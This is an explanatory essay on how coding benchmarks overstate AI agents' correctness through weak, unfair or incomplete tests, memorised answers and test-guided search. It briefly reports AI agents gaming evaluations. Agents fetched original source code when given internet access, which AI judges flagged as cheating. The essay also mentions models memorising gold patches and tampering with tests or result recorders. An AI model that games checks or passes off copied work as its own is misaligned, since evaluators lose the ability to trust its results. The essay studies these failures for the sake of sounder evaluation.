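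They also found weak tests for 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, another subset. One of the 23 comes from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. Its function for fitting a curve to pairs of x and y values had to handle missing data. The original test has data missing from both x and y. A wrong patch passes this test but removes the missing values from each list separately, so if only an x value is missing, the lists end up with different lengths and the function stops with an error.

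The researchers also found a fault in SWE-bench's grading program, which reads the test log to determine which tests passed. Some Django tests print their name on one line and their result on the next, after a short description, and the program treated the description as the name. Correcting this and similar faults changed the recorded tests for 271 of the 500 tasks and exposed 79 wrong patches. The corrections and the new tests together exposed 169 wrong patches.

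The corrections had a small effect on scores. Amazon's Q Developer had led the Verified leaderboard with 55.0%, ahead of a system called devlo with 54.2%. Afterwards, both had 53.6%.

SWE-ABS, from March 2026, is a much more aggressive attempt. It uses GPT-5 in four steps:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the gold patch and the original tests, and writes more tests. It then loosens any that depend on details of the gold patch, such as the exact wording of an error message.
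2. A program finds the nearby lines of code that affect the patched lines or depend on them. GPT-5 adds tests to run any of these that the suite has missed.
3. GPT-5 writes mutants of the gold patch that contain a subtle fault but still pass the original tests. For a file format in which "NO" marks a missing value in any mixture of capitals and small letters, one mutant accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No". A vote among three model judgments decides whether each mutant really behaves differently from the gold patch.
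4. GPT-5 adds tests to reject the faulty mutants that still pass, and loosens any test that rejects a mutant equivalent to the gold patch.

Yu, Cao and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 plausible patches from the 30 leading systems on Verified, and 2,184 of them (19.8%) failed. The top system, from ByteDance, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. The average loss was 14.6 points. At least one patch failed the new tests in 251 of the 500 tasks.

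The tests from step 1 alone would have rejected patches in 190 tasks. Covering more lines in step 2 raised the number to 198, and the mutants raised it to 251. The small gain from covering more lines matches the EvalPlus result, where tests chosen to run more branches caught few of the remaining errors.

The team also applied the method to 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer repairs in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go. The best system had solved only 45.9% of the full benchmark, against 78.8% on Verified, but the new tests lowered scores by 16.5 points on average, about as much as on Verified. Tasks that are hard to solve can therefore still have weak tests.

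### Whether the new tests are fair

Tests written by a model that can see the gold patch may reject correct repairs that work differently. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found this problem in 53 of them. In one task, the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying a certain type of data. The gold patch displays the data safely and happens to shorten it to 42 characters. One of the new tests required the output to stay within that length, though the issue doesn't call for a limit.

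The team counted 2,184 rejected patches after correcting the tests in those 53 tasks. When they left those tasks out instead, the new tests rejected 1,683 patches, or 15.2%, and the average score fell by 11.2 points. This lower count still depends on the team's judgement that the tests for the other 447 tasks are fair.

The team's other checks provide less reassurance. Step 4 loosens tests that reject an equivalent mutant, but in their example the mutant is the gold patch without its comment, so any test that accepts one accepts the other. The team also read 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic, 35 to incomplete repairs and the rest to smaller mistakes. They sorted the patches by type of error and had no category for correct patches that had been wrongly rejected.

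Running the new tests on many correct repairs by different programmers would be a better check, but each SWE-bench task has only one gold patch. Contest problems come with thousands of human solutions, which researchers used to discover that CodeContests' tests rejected many correct ones.

### OpenAI's audits

OpenAI started from the tasks that models fail. For its February 2026 audit, it chose the 138 tasks in Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions:

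- In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests require details of the gold patch that a correct repair doesn't need.
- In 18.8%, the tests check behaviour that the description doesn't ask for.
- The other 5.1% have miscellaneous problems.

The first two groups cause false rejections. One task is to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, include type information in its diagrams. The gold patch does this with a new function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name. The name does not appear in the issue, so a working solution that gives the function another name fails before the tests start. In a SymPy task, the original pull request fixed three issues. The task describes only one of them, but its tests check all three.

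These tests, like the weak ones, come from the habit of writing tests for a finished patch. The developer can safely use the patch's function names and leave out cases that the patch obviously handles.

A model may pass an unfair test because it has memorised the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included a statement that Django had added a parameter with that name in about version 4.1. OpenAI found that all the leading models it examined could reproduce some gold patches or details of task descriptions from memory. It stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

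OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks based on their descriptions, tests and models' attempts, and two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%).

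Most of the broken tasks had tests that were too strict, or descriptions that were misleading or left out requirements. Tests that checked too little, and so let incomplete repairs pass, were the main problem in 4.1% of Pro's tasks according to the agent review and 9.4% according to the engineers, the largest disagreement between the two reviews. OpenAI considers the agent review conservative because the engineers more often found several problems in the same task.

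Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best score on Pro had reached 80.3%. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 56 of the broken ones.

### Why the figures differ

| Study | What it examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877 plausible patches from three systems | Patches that fail one of the developers' other tests | 7.8% |
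| Wang and colleagues | 77 patches that behave differently from the gold patch | Patches that a reader judges to be wrong | 11.0% of all plausible patches (estimate) |
| Yu, Zhu and colleagues | 584 plausible patches on 26 tasks with weak tests | Patches that fail a new test | 15.7% |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues | 11,041 plausible patches from 30 systems | Patches that fail a new test | 19.8% |
| OpenAI, on Verified | 138 tasks that o3 often failed | Tasks with a serious flaw | 59.4% |
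| OpenAI, on Pro | 731 tasks, with a close review of 286 | Broken tasks | 27.4% or 34.1% |

The first four results are shares of patches, and the last two are shares of tasks. The choice of unit alone can change the percentage a lot. SWE-ABS rejected 19.8% of the patches but found weak tests in 50.2% of the tasks, because a task has about 22 plausible patches on average and counts as weakly tested if even one of them is rejected.

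The choice of subset matters as much. UTBoost's 15.7% applies only to tasks that the researchers had already found to have weak tests. When Yu, Cao and colleagues ran UTBoost's tests on their own collection of 11,041 patches from all 500 tasks, the tests rejected 105, or about 1%. OpenAI's 59.4% is 82 of the 138 tasks it audited, which is 16.4% of Verified if the other 362 tasks are all sound. That is still well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had given as the share of flawed tasks.

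The two kinds of study also detect opposite errors. Models keep failing tasks with unfair tests, so OpenAI's selection for the first audit was bound to include many of these. Tasks with weak tests are easy to pass and would seldom have been selected. The studies of plausible patches start from the passes instead, so they can't find correct patches that the benchmark rejected. A low rate of one error in these results therefore doesn't show that the other is rare.

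The two studies also define a mistake differently. SWE-ABS's new tests rejected a patch from at least one of 13 systems in 97 of its 150 tasks from Pro (64.7%). A task counted even if the patch failed only in a rare case, and the sample was limited to tasks that at least one system had passed. OpenAI's engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, a figure that includes only tasks the filter had flagged.

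Among the plausible patches, 7.8% failed the developers' other tests and are almost certainly wrong. Estimates above that rise with the number of unusual inputs that the researchers expect a repair to handle, so these numbers don't give a single error rate for SWE-bench.

### Review by maintainers

In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks in Verified. The patches came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The maintainers did not know which patches came from an AI, and they decided whether they would merge each one or request changes.

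The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches under the same conditions. The projects had merged every one of them years earlier, but the maintainers accepted only about 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. These adjusted rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the models' benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

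That is not the share of patches that don't work. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection:

- The patch doesn't resolve the issue, or has bugs of its own.
- It breaks other code.
- The code is poor, for example because it is long-winded or ignores the project's conventions.

Only the first two are functional failures that a better test suite could in principle catch. The proportions of functional failures and style problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than its predecessor, but the maintainers also found more functional failures among its passing patches. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on many tasks that earlier patches had failed, but the maintainers rejected these new patches for code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 did considerably worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

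METR also tried a more lenient standard, under which a patch passed if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being ready to merge. About 85% of the human patches passed. The models' adjusted scores were still about half their benchmark scores, so the gap isn't due only to maintainers rejecting nearly finished patches over small details.

METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. Better instructions might remove many of the style objections. The maintainers could not run the usual automatic checks, and some may have recognised the human patches, which are part of the projects' history. The study covers one benchmark and one way of running the models, and METR notes that newer models might do better. METR also found that the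 maintainers' scores rose more slowly than the benchmark's, but calls this evidence weak because the result depends on which models are included.

The maintainers also looked for false rejections. Among 31 patches that had failed the benchmark's tests, covering 27 tasks, they found a valid repair for only one task. This is compatible with OpenAI's much higher figure, because OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model kept failing. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, and they are too few to measure how often unfair tests occur.

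### Security patches that only stop the crash

SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests come from developers who understood the fault. Many benchmarks of security repairs test a patch on only one input, a proof of concept that made the original program crash. The person who reported the flaw often supplies this input. These benchmarks count the flaw as fixed if the patched program no longer crashes on it.

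*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. Its compiler places up to 14 arguments of a function call in separate slots and packs 15 or more into an array. For one kind of assignment, the compiler used the wrong limit and left 15 arguments unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the compiled program then treated an ordinary value as the array and read memory it shouldn't have.

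The mruby developers corrected the limit in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check, where the crash occurred, that the first argument is an array. This stops the reported crash, which involved replacing part of a string, but replacing part of an array in the same way still triggers the flaw. If the first argument happens to be an array, the check succeeds and mruby silently uses that array's contents as the arguments.

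Agents often patch the place where a program crashes. OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of 300 tasks in an older benchmark that checks only the supplied input. In 81% of its patches, it changed a function that was active when the program crashed. Shen and colleagues found that it still did so in 64% of the cases where the developers had made their repair elsewhere.

Their own benchmark has 213 tasks in C and C++, and in each one the real fault lies outside the functions active at the crash. The three best agents stopped the supplied crash in more than 97% of these tasks. When they were also tested on other inputs that trigger the same flaw, their scores fell to between 75% and 82%. When the patched program also had to pass the project's unit tests and behave like the reference repair on harmless inputs, their scores fell to roughly half. Across 11 agents, checking only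 the supplied input overstated the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average.

The selection makes these tasks harder than repairing typical security flaws, because a patch at the point of the crash is seldom the right repair. A test that requires the same output as the reference could also reject a valid repair that handles some harmless input differently.

*P2Patch* (2026) tested each repair with an attacker. After a patch had blocked the input that originally exposed the flaw, the attacker searched for another way to trigger it. In 41% of runs, it found an input that got past such a patch, and running the program confirmed that the flaw remained.

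A patch can also remove the flaw but break legitimate uses of the program. PHP's `range` function produces a list of values between two endpoints. A fault made it treat some mixtures of types as if both endpoints were text, which could crash the program. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) compares two repairs. PHP's developers corrected the condition that recognises mixed types, while a more defensive patch reports an error if either endpoint isn't text. Both stop the crash and pass all the tests that PHP already had. But the defensive patch rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, a valid call in which PHP should convert the text to a number. The developers had added a test of this call along with their repair.

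Le and colleagues collected such tests for 112 flaws in 84 projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* that the newest of the three Claude models Le's team compared stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the developers' tests only about 61% of the time, so about a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed those tests.

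Some of those patches may be acceptable repairs. The developers' tests come from the same kind of source as SWE-bench's, and can likewise require a design choice that the bug report doesn't mention. Le and colleagues describe the developers' tests as a record of what the developers intended, which is a stricter standard than removing the flaw. They also found a correct repair that the benchmark recorded as a failure because the agent had added its own test to the file where the developers' test belonged, and the two changes conflicted.

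## Benchmarks that ask for a whole program

A bug report leaves many details of a repair unspecified, so a reasonable patch can fail a project's own tests. This problem would be worse for a whole program, because nobody can describe everything a large program does in a page or two. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using a finished program as the description. They give the program to an AI agent and ask it to write another that behaves the same way.

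The agent can run the original program and read its user documentation, but it can't read the code. It has to write source code in any programming language and a script that builds it. It has no internet access and may take up to 1,000 steps and six hours. A hidden test suite then grades the result. The 200 tasks come from open-source projects and range from a 212-line utility to SQLite, the PHP interpreter and FFmpeg.

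### How an agent writes the tests

Few of these projects came with suitable tests. Of the 200, 59 had none, and most of the others had mainly unit tests, which call functions inside the source code and are no use for a program with different functions. Yang and colleagues therefore had an agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, produce a suite for each program:

1. The agent reads the original's source code, documentation and existing tests, and runs the program on varied inputs.
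2. It records what it observes as assertions about printed text, exit codes and files. It also adopts any of the developers' tests that work from outside the program. These make up about a fifth of the final total.
3. It measures how many of the original's lines the suite runs, and writes more tests to reach the rest.
4. A checking program flags weak assertions, and the agent revises them. It flags tests that check only the exit code, accept either of two outputs, or look for a piece of text shorter than 15 characters.
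5. The researchers run every test on the original several times and on a dummy, a trivially wrong program. They discard any test that the original sometimes fails or the dummy passes.

This produced 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task. The repeated measurement in step 3 greatly increased the number. When the researchers simply asked the agent for a comprehensive suite, it wrote about 28 tests per task.

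By comparison, *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grades 38 whole Python applications on only 10 to 19 functional tests each. One application, the code-colouring tool Pygments, has about 109,500 lines. The tests also depend on the names of an application's modules. GPT-5.2's score on one task rose from 17% to 67% when the instructions included the expected names. ProgramBench doesn't have this problem, because its tests only run the finished program.

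In a sample of 100 ProgramBench tasks, the agent-written test suites ran an average of 79.7% of the original program's lines, against 56.8% for the developers' own tests. These averages give small and large projects equal weight. The agent's coverage was 61.6% for PHP, 46.7% for FFmpeg and 13.0% for Doxygen, which generates documentation from source code. In principle, a copy of Doxygen could pass without reproducing anything the other 87% of the original's lines do. In a fairer comparison, limited to twelve projects that already had substantial whole-program tests, the developers' tests covered 66.1% of the lines on average and the agent's covered 62.2%.

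### Weak checks that remain

Without the checks on assertion quality, the dummy passed an average of 18.5% of a task's tests. With them it passed 3.7%, and the researchers then removed the tests it still passed. Loose assertions had also inflated the scores of four leading models, which were 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the same tasks with the stricter tests, although the models' ranking stayed the same.

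Running a dummy removes only the tests that a program can pass by doing almost nothing. One of the FFmpeg tests that Yang and colleagues print as an example has the program generate a short, silent WAV sound file and checks that it begins with the letters RIFF, as WAV files do. The test then has the program make an unchanged copy of the file and checks that the two are identical.

The last comparison requires the two files to match exactly, but the program under test produces both. A program that ignored its instructions and always printed the four letters RIFF would pass. The test checks a metamorphic relation, like the one between e^0.3 and e^−0.3, and has the same weakness. A stricter test would have compared the new program's sound file with one recorded from the original.

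In another printed example, the database DuckDB loads a table containing Alice and Bob and has to list the names of people whose value is above 150. The test checks that the output contains "Bob" and doesn't contain "Alice", so a program that printed Bob's whole row instead of just his name would pass. "Bob" is shorter than the 15 characters in the checking rules, so some weak assertions evidently remained after the revisions.

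Other tests in the same suites would very probably catch both faulty programs. But passing 770 tests of such uneven strength is weaker evidence that a program is correct than matching the original in 770 exact comparisons.

### What the original program settles

If the original program always does the same thing on the same input, the only acceptable result for an input x is what the original does on x. In the notation of the first section, A(x) has one member. An agent can find out how to handle an empty file by running the original on one.

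This removes the main cause of unfair tests in SWE-bench, where a hidden test may check a detail the agent had no way to learn. Yang and colleagues reviewed all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented option. They identified five programs, including a calculator and a molecular simulator, whose output might depend on details such as the order of arithmetic operations, but found no assertions about such details in those programs' test suites.

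A drawback is that accidental behaviour in the original program becomes a requirement. Yang and colleagues accept this because they found no reliable way to separate meaningful behaviour from accidents. For example, the eighth decimal digit of a result may be irrelevant in one program and essential in another. A faithful copy must also reproduce the original's bugs and, for some of these programs, error messages that print a line number from the original's source code.

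The original program can also supply the right answer for any new test. To extend a suite, someone only has to choose another input, run the original on it and record what happens. This is an advantage over most testing, where working out the expected result can be the hardest part. But somebody still has to choose the inputs, and any grading uses a finite list of them. The rule of three also doesn't give a failure rate for a program that passes, because the test-writing agent didn't draw its inputs at random.

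The agent that rebuilds the program has to sample the original's behaviour too. Four models that Yang and colleagues studied in detail spent 23% to 34% of their actions on running or inspecting the original. In *SpecFirst*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave this work to a separate agent, which wrote a specification before a second agent started to code. The share of tests passed rose by 6.9% to 21.3%, depending on the model, so at least some failures had come from poor exploration. If neither the agent nor the test writer tries a certain combination of options, the new program can handle it wrongly and still pass every test.

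These tests can't check some requirements, whatever the inputs. ProgramBench doesn't measure speed or memory, so a copy could pass while running thousands of times slower than the original. The tests also can't establish that the agent wrote the program itself, since the original source code would pass all of them. When Yang and colleagues allowed internet access in an experiment, a panel of AI judges flagged cheating in 20% to 36% of the tasks for three of the four models, mostly because the agent had looked up the source code. The judges often disagreed about what counted as cheating, so the researchers cut off internet access instead.

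### What a full pass shows

Yang and colleagues tested nine models, and none of them passed all the tests on any task. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks.

The researchers call their evaluation a "lower bound" on correctness, because a program that fails is definitely wrong, while one that passes may still differ from the original on untested inputs. But this reasoning makes the share of programs that pass an upper bound on the share that are correct. If 20 of 200 programs pass every test, the other 180 are wrong and some of the 20 may be too, so at least 180 are wrong and at most 20 are correct.

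A score of zero therefore means that none of the 1,800 programs in the study was a complete copy, however many behaviours the suites overlooked. The quality of the suites matters much more once models begin to solve tasks, because some of the programs that pass may be incomplete.

All of this assumes that the tests reject only incorrect programs. A program has to pass every test to count as a solution, so one faulty test can make a task impossible. If one test in 1,000 wrongly rejected correct programs and such tests were scattered at random, a suite of 770 tests would contain at least one of them about 54% of the time. Adding tests therefore increases the chance of rejecting a correct program as well as the chance of catching a wrong one.

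Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), an interview with John Yang, reports that the score rose from zero about a week after the release, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved one task. One task is 0.5% of the benchmark, which is consistent with the figure of under 1% that Chen and colleagues give for the strongest models, including GPT-5.5.

Newer models come much closer when they don't have to explore the original program. In TestSuiteBench, where they worked from a full written specification, the best two passed more than 90% of the tests, although that figure doesn't show how many programs they finished.

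### Partial scores

When hardly any program passes every test, the share of tests passed is the only measure that separates the models. Yang and colleagues consider this percentage useful only for comparing models. They warn against reading a score of 90% as a program that is 90% finished, and note that even one failed test can point to a fundamental flaw.

Consider a command-line spreadsheet tool with 1,000 tests. An agent builds everything except the formulas:

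| Feature | Share of the original's code | Tests | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options, help text and error messages | 3% | 900 | 900 |
| Sorting and filtering | 17% | 60 | 60 |
| Formulas | 80% | 40 | 0 |
| Whole program | 100% | 1,000 | 960 |

The new spreadsheet program has no formulas, and the features it does have account for only 20% of the original's code. It still passes 96% of the tests, so its pass rate overstates how complete it is.

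For each feature j, let wⱼ be its share of the tests, vⱼ its share of the program, and sⱼ the fraction of its tests that pass. The test score is the sum of wⱼsⱼ over all features. If sⱼ is a fair measure of how much of a feature works, the share of the program that works is the sum of vⱼsⱼ. The gap between them is

Σ (wⱼ − vⱼ)sⱼ,

which here is (0.90 − 0.03) + (0.06 − 0.17) + 0 = 0.76, or 76 percentage points. The gap disappears if each feature's share of the tests equals its share of the program, but nothing in the construction of a suite ensures this. Line coverage doesn't, because one complicated formula can run thousands of lines while each error message may need its own test.

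A score can also understate how much of a program works. Suppose a second agent builds the whole tool, including formulas, but misspells the program's name in a line that every command in the first group prints. It fails 900 tests and scores 10%, although correcting one word would raise its score to 100%.

The weights vⱼ depend on what the score is for. Lines of code are a rough guide to how much work remains, but a user who only wants to sort tables would give formulas a weight of zero. A program therefore has no single percentage of completeness for a test score to estimate.

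One ProgramBench task is to rebuild gomplate, a tool that fills in text templates and has a large library of functions arranged in groups. Chen and colleagues followed GPT-5.5 as it worked on this task. The agent read the full list of groups on its fourth turn but did not mention six of them in the next 25 turns. Its program included 17 groups but omitted those six, which made 126 tests fail.

More than a quarter of the groups were missing, but the effect on the score depends on how many other tests there are. In a suite of 770 tests, the median size, the 126 failures would lower the score by 16 percentage points. In the largest ProgramBench suite, which has 14,645 tests, they would lower it by less than one point.

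A broken function can also earn partial credit. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller model, used the wrong argument and result types in gomplate's `Seq` function, which produces a sequence of numbers. It rewrote the surrounding code five times without correcting the types. The function failed 25 of its 43 tests, but the 18 it passed still counted towards the program's score.

Even the ranking of models can depend on which partial measure one chooses. Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests on 3.0% of tasks, compared with 2.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.6 passed a slightly higher share of tests on average, 52.0% against 51.2%. Both differences are too small to mean much.

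### Duplicate tests and ProgramBench Vetted

Duplicate tests affect partial scores, but not whether a program passes the whole suite, since a program that passes a test will normally pass its duplicates. Suppose a program has 100 distinct behaviours, 20 of which concern its help text, and a reimplementation gets those 20 and 20 others right. With one test for each behaviour, it scores 40%. If the suite contains ten versions of every help test, there are 280 tests and the same reimplementation passes 220 of them, or 79%.

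Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is a set of 50 tasks of the same kind, which its makers designed after auditing the original benchmark. They wanted to prevent a task from awarding most of its score for "reproducing a shallow interface". Their process differs from the original in several ways:

- Up to 15 separate runs, using five leading models, write tests for each program. The tests must pass on the original and fail on a dummy, as before.
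- A further stage removes tests that repeat one another, and tests whose checks another test already includes.
- AI agents called judges inspect the environment and the tests for faults such as leaked source code. Other agents, called doctors, try to repair what the judges find.
- Adversarial agents look for ways to earn credit without doing the task.
- Researchers take over tasks that the agents repeatedly fail to repair, and make the final decision on every task.

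Removing duplicates should make partial scores more meaningful, and it matters even more if developers use those scores to train models, which is one of Vetto's purposes. But it doesn't make each feature's share of the tests match its importance. In the spreadsheet example, the 900 tests of options and messages could all be distinct, in which case none would be removed and the tool without formulas would still score 96%.

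### MirrorCode

*MirrorCode*, which Epoch AI developed with METR, is a similar benchmark with 25 target programs. The agent again receives documentation and a program that it can run but not read. It also sees about two thirds of the tests and can run its code against them at any time. The rest, 34% on average, stay hidden.

The hidden tests rule out a program that only looks up stored answers, but they aren't fully independent of the visible tests. For each program, both sets come from one collection, which Epoch built from the original developers' tests, real data and AI-assisted generation. A program could pass both sets and still lack a feature that no test in the collection covers.

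MirrorCode requires everything a program prints, including error messages, to match the original program's output exactly. This rules out assertions as loose as the search for "Bob". A task counts as solved only if every test passes.

That last rule caused some confusion about the benchmark's best-known result. Epoch announced that Claude Opus 4.7 had rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch estimates that a human engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. Clark (2026) repeated in a newsletter that the model had solved the task. According to a footnote on Epoch's page, the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing one unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates, so they had not solved the task under MirrorCode's rule.

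Epoch considers those versions near-perfect, which seems reasonable because someone looked at the one failed test and judged that it concerned a minor feature. The score would still be 99.95% if that test were the only test of something important.

According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 led early MirrorCode results with 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks. Epoch estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Opus 4.7 had solved none of the tasks on ProgramBench.

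Several differences between the benchmarks could explain this. Epoch chose programs it believed an engineer could rebuild from the available information, while Yang and colleagues took almost any suitable open-source project. MirrorCode also allows far more work. One of its largest tasks ran for 19 days and cost $2,600, whereas Opus 4.7 cost an average of $3.81 per ProgramBench task.

On ProgramBench, however, agents ended 98.1% of their runs voluntarily rather than by reaching a limit, and half of all runs passed no more than about 32% of the tests. These agents have to judge for themselves when a program is complete, while agents on MirrorCode can tell from failing visible tests that there is more to do. This probably accounts for part of the difference, but neither study separates it from the effects of budget and choice of programs.

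Memorisation could raise scores on both benchmarks, since the original programs are public and models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened its programs for signs of memorisation. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the results, though Epoch doesn't rule out some effect.

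Scores on the current MirrorCode leaderboard are not comparable with the early ones, because the leaderboard uses a harder set of programs and more generous limits than the version in the paper. It leaves out the small programs and covers 15 medium and large ones, each in two programming languages, and allows ten billion tokens and seven days per attempt.

### A C compiler that passed 99% of most suites

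Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, describes a much larger program built almost entirely by AI agents. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working without internet access, wrote a C compiler, a program that translates source code in the C language into instructions a processor can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced about 100,000 lines of Rust code at a cost of just under $20,000.

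C compilers are decades old, so good test suites already existed. The new compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini tried, including the "torture tests" for GCC, a widely used free compiler. It also compiled large real programs, among them SQLite, FFmpeg, PostgreSQL and a working version of Linux for three processor families.

Carlini had given the same project to earlier models, and Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile a single large project. Opus 4.6's compiler also reached 99% on the suites before it could build Linux. A typical suite consists of many small programs that each use a few features of the language, whereas the Linux kernel combines a great many features, and a single wrong instruction can stop it from starting.

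Linux was also a difficult test to learn from, because a failure showed only that something was wrong somewhere in thousands of files. All 16 agents kept working on the same bug. Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference implementation. A new test program compiled a random selection of the files with Claude's compiler and the rest with GCC. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the selected files. If it failed, the test program could compile some of those files with GCC instead and try again, until it had narrowed down the cause. The agents could then work on different bugs. Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler compiled two particular files together, and finding those required testing pairs.

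The finished compiler still had important gaps:

- An ordinary PC processor starts Linux in an old 16-bit mode. The compiler's code for this stage took up more than 60 kilobytes, but Linux allows only 32, so the compiler calls GCC to do this part.
- Its own assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were unreliable. Carlini used GCC's versions for the demonstration.
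- It could not build every project and was not ready to replace an ordinary compiler.
- The programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of its own optimisations switched on and all of GCC's switched off.

A 99% pass rate doesn't show any of this. A test that runs a small compiled program and checks its output can pass even if the program is slow or GCC's assembler and linker assembled and linked it. Even the most demanding test, starting Linux on a PC, passed with GCC's help. The result also depends on which other tools are available during the test.

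The last few failures might not have been quick to fix either. Carlini tried hard to remove several of the limitations, but new features and fixes often broke something that had worked before. Carlini warns that when agents work unsupervised, people can easily see tests pass and assume the program is finished, when it seldom is.

Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code. In a passage that Willison quotes, he describes the compiler as more like a "competent textbook implementation" than an experiment, and compares it to what a strong team of undergraduates might write.

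## When code is produced in order to pass the tests

The agents that built the C compiler could run tests as they worked and change the code when one failed. Most programmers use tests this way, and it usually improves their programs. But it also makes passing those tests weaker evidence that the program is correct, because their results guided how the code was written.

Suppose a search tries r wrong programs for every correct one and keeps whatever passes the suite. Correct programs always pass, and each wrong one passes with probability f. For every correct program that passes, about r·f wrong ones pass too, so the share of correct programs among those that pass is

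1 / (1 + r·f).

With f = 0.01, the suite rejects 99% of all wrong programs.

| Wrong programs tried per correct one (r) | Wrong programs that pass per correct one | Share of passing programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 99.0% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 90.9% |
| 100 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |

Every row uses the same suite, but a passing program is almost certainly correct in the first row and almost certainly wrong in the last. If r grows tenfold, f has to fall to a tenth of its value to keep the share the same.

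Running the same search for longer doesn't change r, so it doesn't raise the share. The ratio gets worse if the task is harder, the source of the candidates is weaker, or the search covers a wider range of programs.

In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) compared the number of patches that pass the tests with the number that are correct. They studied SPR and Prophet, two systems that repair programs by making small changes to suspicious lines and running the developers' tests on each result. Their benchmark had 69 real faults in eight open-source programs. For 45 of the faults, none of the candidates was correct, and no fault had more than four correct candidates. In every program except PHP, passing patches typically outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one, and by up to a thousand to one. For PHP, which had about ten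 times as many tests as any of the others, the ratio was only tens to one.

Wider search spaces contained correct patches for more faults, but the systems often repaired fewer. Testing the extra candidates took time, and a wrong patch was more likely to pass the tests before the search reached a correct one.

Prophet still did far better than a random pick. It had learned from past human repairs which changes are likely to be right, and it tried those first. In its standard configuration, the candidates included a correct patch for 19 faults, and for 15 of those the first patch to pass the tests was correct. This ranking could not have come from the tests, because they also accepted the wrong patches.

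### How much the tests shape the code

The formula treats the candidates as given, but tests can also influence what the candidates look like.

- The author never sees the tests or their results, and submits one program. The tests have then played no part in choosing it, and a pass means as much as it would for any program by an author of that ability.
- The author sees the results and revises the code until it passes. Each revision is another candidate, and the failures also indicate what to change. A revision aimed at a failing test is much more likely to pass it than an arbitrary wrong program is, so f rises along with r.
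- A developer trains a model with test results as the reward. The tests then select the model's habits as well as individual programs, and the model may keep those habits on later tasks where it can't see any tests.

Tampering with the tests or with the software that records their results is a different failure, because the resulting pass carries no information about the code.

### Repairs that removed the feature

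Researchers on automated program repair encountered the selection problem well before language models wrote much code. GenProg, an early system, randomly deleted statements from a faulty program or copied in others from elsewhere in it. It then recombined and further changed the versions that passed the most tests, until one passed them all. Its developers reported that it repaired 55 of 105 faults.

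Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar systems:

| System | Patches examined | Really passed the tests | Correct | Amount to a single deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

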